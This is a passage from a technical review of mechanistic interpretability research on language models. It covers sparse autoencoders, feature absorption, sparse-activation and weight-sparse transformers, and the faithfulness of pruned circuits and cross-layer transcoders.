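Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it by testing how well a few features could predict labeled properties of text, across more than 100 tasks. In layers of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, performance peaked at an L0 of around 200. The directions also became much more similar to one another when L0 fell below about that level, as mixing would cause. Many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100. Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders had an L0 of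 32, as did most of Heap and colleagues', but these were trained on other models, for which the best L0 may be different.

This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that automated scores favor sparser autoencoders. One possible explanation is that the mixing changes the direction a feature adds to the reconstruction, while the automated score depends only on when the feature is active. A feature could fire only on French poetry and earn a high score, yet have a direction that includes part of something unrelated. None of these experiments tested whether people found the features easier to understand at an L0 of 200.

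### Features with gaps

Sparsity can also affect when a feature is active. Jin and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on words starting with S, but not on "short" or "small", because features for those words fire instead. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues found this effect, called feature absorption, in hundreds of language-model autoencoders.

Absorption happens because it makes the activations sparser. Suppose "short" should activate the general feature at a strength of 3 and a perpendicular feature for the word itself at a strength of 4, for an L1 penalty of 7. If the word's own feature tilts to include the general direction, it can produce the same vector alone, at a strength of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. The penalty falls from 7 to 5 and L0 falls from 2 to 1, with no increase in error. Training therefore favors an autoencoder whose general feature doesn't activate on "short".

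Jin and colleagues measured how often a general feature failed to fire when a more specific one was present. The table gives averages over five training runs of each method, with $k$ set to 100. Matryoshka autoencoders learn small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, OrtSAE discourages features from having similar directions, and C2R is Jin and colleagues' own method.

| Training method | Automated score | Absorption rate |
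|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.931 | 0.191 |
| Matryoshka | 0.931 | 0.036 |
| OrtSAE | 0.930 | 0.082 |
| C2R | 0.931 | 0.066 |

The absorption rates differ by a factor of five, but L0 is the same and the automated scores are almost identical, so a reader could not tell from either that one method leaves far more gaps than another.

The automated score misses these gaps because of how researchers choose the test passages. Suppose a collection has 1,000 texts about dogs, and a feature is active on 10 of them and on nothing else. The obvious label is "dogs". Researchers test the label on passages that activate the feature and on others, usually drawn at random from the collection. Few of the random passages are about dogs, so a judge using the label will get nearly every prediction right. The feature has perfect precision, but its coverage is only 1%, so anyone who used it to find texts about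 dogs would miss the other 99%.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how reliably features activate on text similar to passages that already activate them. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature. They didn't use a written description of the feature, so a vague description couldn't lower the result. In an autoencoder with about a million features, they found 1,347 with automated scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated on no more than a fifth.

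Tian and colleagues had people compare the generated passages with the originals to check whether the language model had written similar ones. The annotators, who included at least one of the researchers, did not know where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it.

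The 82 features are only 6% of those with high scores, so most of the easily described features passed this test. However, Tian and colleagues excluded features that were rare or depended on longer stretches of text, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. The excluded features could be better or worse.

Across autoencoders, features covered similar texts slightly better when L0 was higher, the opposite of the pattern in the automated scores. Dictionary size made a bigger difference. Average coverage fell from 92–94% with about 65,000 features to 85–87% with about a million, whereas Gulko and colleagues' interpretability score rose with dictionary size. A larger dictionary may therefore contain features that are easier to describe but less reliable as detectors. This matters to an auditor who takes an inactive feature as evidence that something is absent.

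### Better training, shorter descriptions and plain neurons

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. The results on absorption support this to some extent, because they show that different training can reduce a problem that existing scores miss. C2R penalizes features with similar directions when they share activity that one of them could handle. It reduced absorption by about two-thirds compared with BatchTopK, without making reconstruction less accurate. Matryoshka autoencoders reduced absorption further but reconstructed the activations slightly less well. Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka features also became less reliable as the dictionary grew, so these autoencoders did not solve the coverage problem. Jin and colleagues did not test whether people understood the features better after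 absorption fell.

Another reply is that sparsity is the wrong target. In *Interpretability as compression* (2024), Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed using description length instead, which is the amount of information needed to write down the activations using the dictionary. A low L0 doesn't guarantee a short description, because each feature takes more bits to identify when the dictionary is larger. Picking out one feature takes 16 bits in a dictionary of 65,536 and 10 bits in a dictionary of 1,024. Ignoring the bits needed to record how strongly each feature is active, five features from the larger dictionary take 80 bits and seven from the smaller one take 70, so the smaller dictionary gives a shorter description despite its higher L0.

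Description length penalizes larger dictionaries, whereas L0 ignores dictionary size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method can only compare autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction error. Changing L0 in a dictionary of fixed size also changes the error, so description length can't be used to choose L0 in that case. A description that takes fewer bits may also not be easier for people to understand. In Lage and colleagues' experiments with rules, named concepts shortened the rules but slowed readers down.

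Sparse explanations may also be possible without an autoencoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked the parts by estimated influence and tested circuits of the highest-ranked ones, holding other parts of the same kind at their average values. A circuit of about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, and removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of it. Circuits of autoencoder features that performed equally well were no smaller.

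Earlier comparisons favored autoencoders partly because researchers measured neurons at the output of each MLP layer (the part of a transformer block that contains the neurons), after a weight matrix has mixed them together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that mixing, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a more accurate way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model itself, whereas an autoencoder always leaves some of the activation unexplained. A circuit built from autoencoder features may have to include that remainder as a part nobody can interpret.

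Arora and colleagues did not test whether people could recognize or describe what the 200 neurons do. In the image experiments, people understood combinations of neurons better than single neurons. The same could be true in language models, so circuits of the same size may not be equally easy to understand.

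## Language models built with sparser activations

Researchers can try to build a model whose neurons are easier to read, instead of searching a finished model for readable directions. One way is to change the activation function so that fewer neurons fire strongly at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried a mild version of this at Anthropic and had people judge the neurons. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, imposed a much stricter limit and used a language model as the judge.

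### Making neurons compete

Most activation functions act on each neuron separately. A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in an MLP layer compete by multiplying each one's input by its share under the softmax function:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

SoLU turns inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) into outputs of about (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02), increasing the ratio of the large values to the small ones from 4 to about 80. Hoyer sparsity rises from 0.29 to 0.57, while L0 stays at 4 because no value becomes exactly zero. SoLU also shrinks a feature spread over many neurons more than one that has its own neuron, which encourages features to align with individual neurons.

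Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalization after SoLU, which subtracts the layer's average activation and divides by the standard deviation. With this change, models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary models of nearly the same size.

### Blind ratings

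At each of five model sizes, three of the researchers rated 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron looking at about 20 pieces of text that activated it strongly. They marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers it rose from 33% to 42%. That is about five more neurons out of 60, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take people longer than two minutes to recognize.

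The sharpening may not explain all of the improvement, because a 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* also reported in 2023 that changing the activation function could raise automated scores.

The ratings are still some of the best evidence that sparser activations help people, because the raters were blind and the researchers changed the activations deliberately. But the ratings cover only strong activations. The raters did not look for text that fit a neuron's apparent rule but did not activate it, so they could have missed the kind of gaps that absorption causes in autoencoder features.

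### What normalization brings back

Elhage and colleagues also suspected that SoLU was hiding some features. In a layer of eight neurons, for example, one feature might have its own neuron and produce the input (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), while another spreads over four neurons and produces (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0). Both vectors have a length (L2 norm) of 4. The table shows what happens to each feature when it occurs alone, leaving out the learned scaling that layer normalization usually includes.

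| Stage | Own neuron: highest value | Own neuron: length | Spread out: highest value | Spread out: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| After SoLU | 3.55 | 3.55 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| After normalization | 2.65 | 2.83 | 1.00 | 2.83 |

Elhage and colleagues rated the neurons after SoLU but before normalization. At that point the spread-out feature reaches only 0.44 on any neuron, so it would not appear among the strongest activations of a neuron that sometimes reaches 3.55. But the next part of the model receives the vector after normalization, which gives both features the same length.

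The spread-out feature has this much influence only when no neuron is strongly active. If a fifth neuron receives an input of 4, the four neurons carrying the feature are only 0.21 above the idle ones after normalization, compared with 2 when the feature occurs alone.

Normalization also cancels the division in the softmax formula, because that division scales every neuron in the layer by the same amount. The model would compute the same thing if the activation function were $x_i e^{x_i}$. Some of the difference in size that the raters saw between weak and strong activations therefore had no effect on what the model computed.

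One of the researchers looked for signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they matched that interpretation. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after normalization than before. He did not sort the examples blind, and he tested only one neuron, although the team had the same impression from looking at others.

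The recovery in performance fits this account, since adding normalization would let the model use features that SoLU had suppressed. This evidence is only circumstantial, because normalization can also make training easier. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many more neurons, but they warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had understood all the features.

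They later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the rating method. They had hoped that a neuron with a single meaning at high activation would usually have a single meaning overall. Further experiments made this seem less likely, especially in models designed to have clean strong activations, so the ratings may become less informative once someone optimizes for them.

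### One active neuron with two meanings

Anthropic researchers also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*). This rules out superposition and gives the lowest L0 and entropy an active layer can have, but some neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

They explain this with a single neuron that can only be on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the next token perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three. Its average loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron that fires on two features.

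Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not produce language models whose neurons each have one meaning, and turned to sparse autoencoders instead. But their example has far fewer neurons than features, and there would be less reason for features to share neurons in a wider layer.

### Eight neurons out of 8,192

The Sparse Transformer, published in October 2026, combines sparse activations with very wide layers. It is a small language model with five layers, which Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each MLP layer computes

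$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x))$$

where TopK keeps the 8 largest of 8,192 activations and sets the rest to zero. Rescaling cannot bring back an exact zero, so the layer can't hide weak signals in the way a SoLU layer can. The sparsity applies only to the MLP layers, however. The neurons write to a residual stream with just 256 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap there.

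GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons and then used the descriptions to classify new examples as active or silent. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Automated score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

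The comparison at equal loss rules out poor text prediction as the reason for the sparse model's higher score. A model that predicts text badly might score higher because it has learned only simple patterns, which are easier to describe. The comparison at equal width shows that extra neurons alone don't produce the improvement.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gain to sparsity and not width, but the controls don't show that sparsity would work without the extra width. They report an automated score for only one sparse model, and Bricken and colleagues' argument suggests that neurons in a narrow sparse model might still combine meanings. The sparse model also needed eight times as many neurons as a dense one to reach the same loss.

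### What the judge leaves open

The test may be easier for sparse neurons. On average, a neuron in the Sparse Transformer is active on about one token in a thousand, while a dense neuron can be weakly active on many tokens that its description doesn't cover. The researchers sampled active examples in proportion to activation strength, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Scoring the dense neurons without their weak activations would show how much of the gap remains.

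The score also depends only on when a neuron fires, which is why autoencoder features with nearly fixed random directions could score well in the earlier study by Korznikov and colleagues. A good description of when one of the Sparse Transformer's neurons fires may be a poor guide to its effect on the output, even though the neurons are real parts of the model.

The researchers examined 20 random neurons without independent raters and found a specific meaning for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. They did not do this blind or examine dense neurons for comparison. Their examples also show that weak activations can fit a neuron's apparent meaning less well. One neuron fires most strongly on the punctuation before a surprising object, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". At about a tenth of its peak strength, it also fires on "that" in a sentence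 about a princess who heard that her brother was tired.

### Small circuits and what they omit

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits in the Sparse Transformer. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. When they set every MLP neuron outside an 11-neuron circuit to zero, the model kept about 96% of that probability. When they set only those 11 to zero, it kept about 20%, while removing 11 random neurons made almost no difference. One neuron in the circuit seemed to represent hunger. Setting its activation to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely, which supports that interpretation.

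The researchers repeated the search on 15 more prompts, bringing the total to 16. For 15 of the 16, a circuit of at most 50 neurons preserved 95% of the probability, and the median size was 12. In six of those 15 cases, removing the circuit left between a third and nine-tenths of the original probability. The smallest circuit had three neurons and predicted "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the". Removing it left 90% of the probability, so other neurons could produce the same answer. Someone who read only this circuit would have a short account of one way the model could reach its answer, but would miss the others.

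Korznikov and colleagues built and tested each circuit on a single prompt, so the results don't show whether a circuit would work on similar sentences. They also didn't look for circuits in the dense models, so we can't tell how much sparsity reduced the size of the circuits.

### Known neurons as an answer key

Korznikov and colleagues used the Sparse Transformer's known neurons to check other methods. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one layer, with the correct dictionary size and L0. The autoencoder's closest match to each neuron's output direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.46. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.71. The right L0 was therefore not enough for the autoencoder to recover the model's own units.

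They also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, which it did fairly accurately. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they", words after "together" and expressions of time. Two layers can therefore compute nearly the same thing even when one layer's neurons are much harder to describe.

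### Larger models and sparse routing

Children's stories use a limited range of ideas, so the results may not carry over to more general text. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, had already tried a similar limit on models trained on educational web pages. They kept only the 64 largest values in the hidden state of every layer except the last two. The entropy of each neuron's activity across tokens fell to about 6 or 7, compared with more than 9 in the early layers of an ordinary model. But Heap and colleagues found that low entropy of this kind also occurs in random networks, so it doesn't show that the neurons are meaningful.

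Performance also fell more than Takahashi and colleagues suggest. They describe their largest sparse model as competitive with the ordinary version, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was 33%, compared with 64% for the ordinary version.

Sparsity can also make a model's outputs harder to describe, depending on where researchers impose it. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that divide each MLP layer into 768 small networks called experts and use 38 of them for each token. In the standard design, every selected expert adds to all 768 coordinates of the layer's output. In the paper's own design, each expert writes to a single coordinate that no other expert in the layer uses.

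A language model described the output coordinates, and the researchers scored how much better each description fit its own coordinate than other coordinates. The new design scored 0.523, an ordinary dense model 0.375, and the standard design 0.268. Both designs used equally few experts, but only the new one made the output coordinates sparse. The standard model also predicted text considerably better, with a loss of 2.22 against 2.42 for the new design and 2.45 for the dense model. The models were not compared at equal loss, so the standard model's low score could partly reflect that it had learned more complex things.

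## Language models trained with mostly zero weights

In the Sparse Transformer, few neurons are active at once, but each one still has a weight for every dimension of the residual stream. Anyone tracing a calculation has to follow those connections as well. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI eliminated most such connections by training language models in which as few as 1 in 1,000 weights are nonzero.

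### Training, pruning and counting edges

The models are small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They begin with dense matrices and reduce the number of nonzero weights over about the first half of training. Fewer nonzero weights make a model worse at predicting code. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves its predictions and shrinks its circuits.

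The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks to measure circuits. In each task, the model has to choose between two continuations. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quote. In another, the correct continuation depends on whether a variable defined earlier holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, called a circuit. The model's nodes are its neurons, its attention channels and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They trained an on/off switch for every node, with penalties for wrong answers and for each node kept. Nodes that are off are fixed at their average value over the training data. The circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the correct answer.

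A circuit's size is its number of edges, which are the nonzero weights that connect two of its nodes. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one other adds two edges. Across the tasks, circuits in a weight-sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with a similar loss on Python code.

Part of this difference arises because the metric counts edges. Suppose two circuits each have 20 neurons reading from the same 20 channels. The circuit has 400 edges if every weight is nonzero, but only 20 if 5% of the weights are. A reader has the same neurons and channels to interpret in both cases, so 16 times fewer edges doesn't mean 16 times fewer things to understand. The result was still not guaranteed, since a sparse model could have needed many more nodes for each task.

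Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. They also tried replacing each node's activation with one of just two values, since a node with two possible values is easier to explain than one whose exact strength matters. In models with the same total number of weights, leaving fewer of them nonzero made circuits smaller but generally made this replacement more harmful, though the results were noisy.

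### Closing a string

The researchers therefore interpreted circuits for three tasks by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote, while the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position. The model then closes the string with a double quote if the copied value is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

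OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that this circuit still works without the rest of the model, and that the model fails without the circuit. The circuit is also fairly isolated, since its four main components have only 41 edges in total, including the 9 it uses. A researcher might therefore be able to find it by following connections, without a task in mind.

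The description is still a simplification, because it assumes that the head looks for a quote in the same way at every position. When Gao and colleagues forced the head to do so on all their training data, the loss rose by nearly a fifth as much as when they disabled that part of the head. Some nodes also responded to other things elsewhere in the data.

### Predicting when the model would fail

In the bracket-counting task, the model has to write either one closing bracket or two, depending on whether a list is inside another list. A channel in the circuit detects opening brackets. An attention head then averages the detector's values by attending almost equally to all the preceding tokens. A second head compares this average with a threshold, and the model writes two brackets if the average is above the threshold.

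However, the average also depends on the length of the list. Suppose the detector is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 on everything else, and the threshold is 0.15. A simple list with one opening bracket among 10 tokens averages 0.1, and a nested list of the same length with two averages 0.2, so the model classifies both correctly. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens but still has two opening brackets, its average falls to 0.05 and the model should mistake it for a simple list.

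Gao and colleagues made this prediction and tested it on the unpruned model. The model failed on long nested lists, and its errors followed the strength of the channel that stores the average. They also predicted that extra opening brackets in a comment would raise the average. When they put such a comment before a simple list, the model wrongly closed the list with two brackets.

This is the strongest evidence in the cases so far that a compact circuit gave people real understanding, because the researchers used it to predict mistakes on inputs unlike the ones they had built it from. Predicting the failure on long lists would not mean much alone, since people might expect a small model to struggle with long inputs. The effect of the comment is much harder to guess without knowing how the model works.

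The evidence doesn't show how much sparse weights helped. Similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists, which suggests they use a similar method. Gao and colleagues did not test whether other people could find the flaw from a dense model's circuit, or from a larger circuit in a sparse model.

The researchers also edited the circuit by hand, removing redundant parts and rescaling two nodes to compensate. Its 6 channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217, so they doubt that anyone could easily trace this circuit without starting from the task. They have only a partial explanation for the third task, tracking a variable's type.

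### A circuit for a nonsense task

Whether small circuits can be trusted in general depends on the pruning method. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer weight-sparse models on short stories and mostly reproduced the main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of his three tasks. On the third task, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. He then tested whether the circuits matched what the models were doing.

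One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsensical ones, "is" after male names and "when" after female names. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size was somewhat informative. But a researcher shown only the 30-node circuit would have a compact explanation of something the model doesn't do. This can happen because choosing which nodes to remove is a kind of training, which can create a new behavior as well as isolate an existing one.

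Some nodes also changed meaning. In one pruned model, a node separated questions from statements, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. In a pronoun circuit, an attention head that normally focuses on the name spread its attention evenly over all the words. The circuit still worked because the signals left for the head to copy were strong only on names.

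Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned with examples in which the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender. In those cases the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, compared with 89% when the genders differed, so it can't have been relying mainly on the second name.

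Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the names had the same gender, which means they implemented the wrong rule. A researcher who ran the method once could easily have obtained a small, readable circuit that failed on cases the model handled correctly.

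Finding a different circuit on each run is not always a problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "circuit non-uniqueness" when different circuits preserve a model's performance about equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models and concluded that circuits with different structures carried out the same computation. Drori's circuits gave different answers to the same sentences, so they can't all carry out the same computation.

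### How normalization helps a small circuit pass

Drori suspected that normalization explained some of the small circuits. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Suppose the full model writes a total of 1 in the direction that favors "he" and 10 in other directions. The vector's length is about 10.05, so dividing by it reduces the part favoring "he" to about 0.10.

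If the pruned circuit writes only 0.2 in that direction and 0.2 in the others, the length is about 0.28, and dividing by it raises the part favoring "he" to 0.71. The circuit contains a fifth of the original signal but favors "he" seven times as strongly. It can therefore score well while leaving out most of the nodes that normally produce the answer.

To test this, Drori made normalization in the pruned models divide by the same amounts as in the full model. The pruned models then needed much larger circuits to reach a given loss, consistent with his explanation. In one model, the new circuits did better on sentences with two names of the same gender, but in a smaller model they did worse. Normalization therefore explains some of the compactness, but correcting for it did not reliably make the circuits faithful.

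A step in Gao and colleagues' method could have a similar effect. After pruning, they adjust the scale and offset of the model's output scores, which can turn a weak preference for the right answer into a confident one. They write that they are unsure whether this adjustment is justified in general.

### What the failures imply, and possible remedies

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and says his results are little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. Unlike the original study, he set removed nodes to zero instead of their average values, because this usually gave smaller circuits. He later wrote that average values might have been more faithful, although the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes. A commenter on his post had generally found that average values gave smaller circuits, so the effect on size seems to depend on the models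 or tasks.

This criticism applies more to the claim that circuits are 16 times smaller, which rests on the sizes of pruned circuits, than to the bracket-counting predictions, which Gao and colleagues tested on the full model. Drori suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether weight-sparse models still have smaller circuits.

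One candidate is causal scrubbing. It takes the nodes that an explanation treats as irrelevant and replaces their values with values from other inputs. It also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass this test, though Drori thinks the test may be too strict.

Another commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the excluded nodes to remove. Suppose removing one node raises the score of the correct answer by 3 and removing another lowers it by 3. If a method removes both, the score doesn't change and both look irrelevant. An adversary would remove only the second and expose the mistake. But the adversary needs restrictions, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to break a faithful circuit.

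Better search will not help if the score used to compare circuits ranks the wrong ones higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's after they replaced the signals from outside the circuit. They also checked how well each circuit reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. Among circuits from four automated methods, the circuit with the better score did worse on new prompts in 13% to 24% of pairs.

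The score's accuracy depended heavily on the replacement values. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues altered a known circuit for comparing years and ranked the resulting circuits. The score favored the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values were signals from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. Restoring some of the full model's signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors. This supports their explanation that the score partly reflects how well a circuit copes with artificial inputs. However, their test on new prompts also replaced signals from outside the circuit, so it isn't a perfect standard either.

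### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when each nonzero weight matters across text like the model's training data, without choosing a task or pruning a circuit. They set one weight to zero at a time, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. A rule might be that the current word is "import" or "from".

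To test a rule, the researchers removed a weight and measured how much of the resulting increase in loss went away when they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. The rule's score is the smaller of the first share and 1 minus the second. For example, if the shares are 90% and 10%, the rule scores 0.9. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text.

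The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The sparse code model comes from Gao and colleagues, and both story models come from Drori. In the last column, passing required a reliably high average score over ten more samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
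| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse story model's success rate was less than twice the dense model's on the text used to write the rules, but about six times as high under the strictest test. Most of the apparent successes in dense models therefore came from rules that happened to fit particular samples. Even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights had no rule that passed the strictest test.

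Removing one weight from a dense model usually changes very little, so the weight's role is harder to measure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models also did better on weights with similar effects, but the dense models had few weights with large effects to compare. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

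The test could also miss weights whose role depends on meaning or on distant text, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 with rules about the current token alone, but 0.83 when a rule could also include the previous eight tokens.

Examining a neuron's weights can add detail that its activations don't show. One neuron in the code model seemed to detect numbers. The rules for its nine input weights suggested more specific roles, with some weights responding to one-digit numbers and others to two- or three-digit numbers. But these rules predict when a weight matters, but not what it does. No people took part in the scoring, so the study doesn't show whether people could combine thousands of such rules to understand the model.

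### Sparse connections for existing models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce competitive models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small networks called bridges to translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A second attempt on a different task had a weaker effect.

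Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, found a cheaper approach. They approximated each weight matrix *W* of a trained model as a product of two sparse matrices:

$$W \approx AB$$

The numbers passed from *A* to *B* become new units, each with few connections. The small version of GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.44 after all 48 of its attention and MLP matrices were replaced and the surviving weights adjusted. A weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but needed more than 100 times as much text.

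Yan and colleagues also extracted circuits from both models. On two of the four tasks, removing circuits from the model trained from scratch caused almost no harm or even improved its answers, so the circuits were not necessary for those tasks. This result provides little evidence about Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, because nearly a third of the weights in the model trained from scratch were nonzero. Yan and colleagues also chose nodes by estimated influence, which Gao and colleagues had found much less effective than learning what to prune.

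### Explanations that skip a step

Transcoders are a more common way to trace circuits in an existing model. Researchers replace each MLP layer with a transcoder and trace how its few active features affect those in later layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers. This makes circuits shorter because the same feature doesn't have to be repeated at every layer.

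*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that these shorter circuits can omit real steps. The researchers built a two-layer network that takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and reports whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. The first layer makes the individual comparisons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

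The second layer combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If *a* and *b* differ, either *e* or *f* is 1. Otherwise, both are 0. The same is true of *g* and *h* for the other pair, so the final value is 1 only when the two values in each pair differ.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its eight first-layer features worked like a lookup table. Four of them each activated for one of the input combinations whose answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The transcoder's circuit therefore went from the inputs to the answer in one step, although the real network needs two. A transcoder trained to reproduce each layer separately kept both steps.

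The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. An active feature can write to more layers without raising L0, whereas a new feature in a later layer raises it by 1. Many transcoders instead use a penalty based on the size of a feature's combined outputs. One feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers then has a penalty of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features would have a total penalty of 4. Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders has a similar cause.

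Real language models show signs of the same problem. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while transcoders trained to reproduce each layer separately had no such imbalance. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the measured contributions to the output came from features in the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder.

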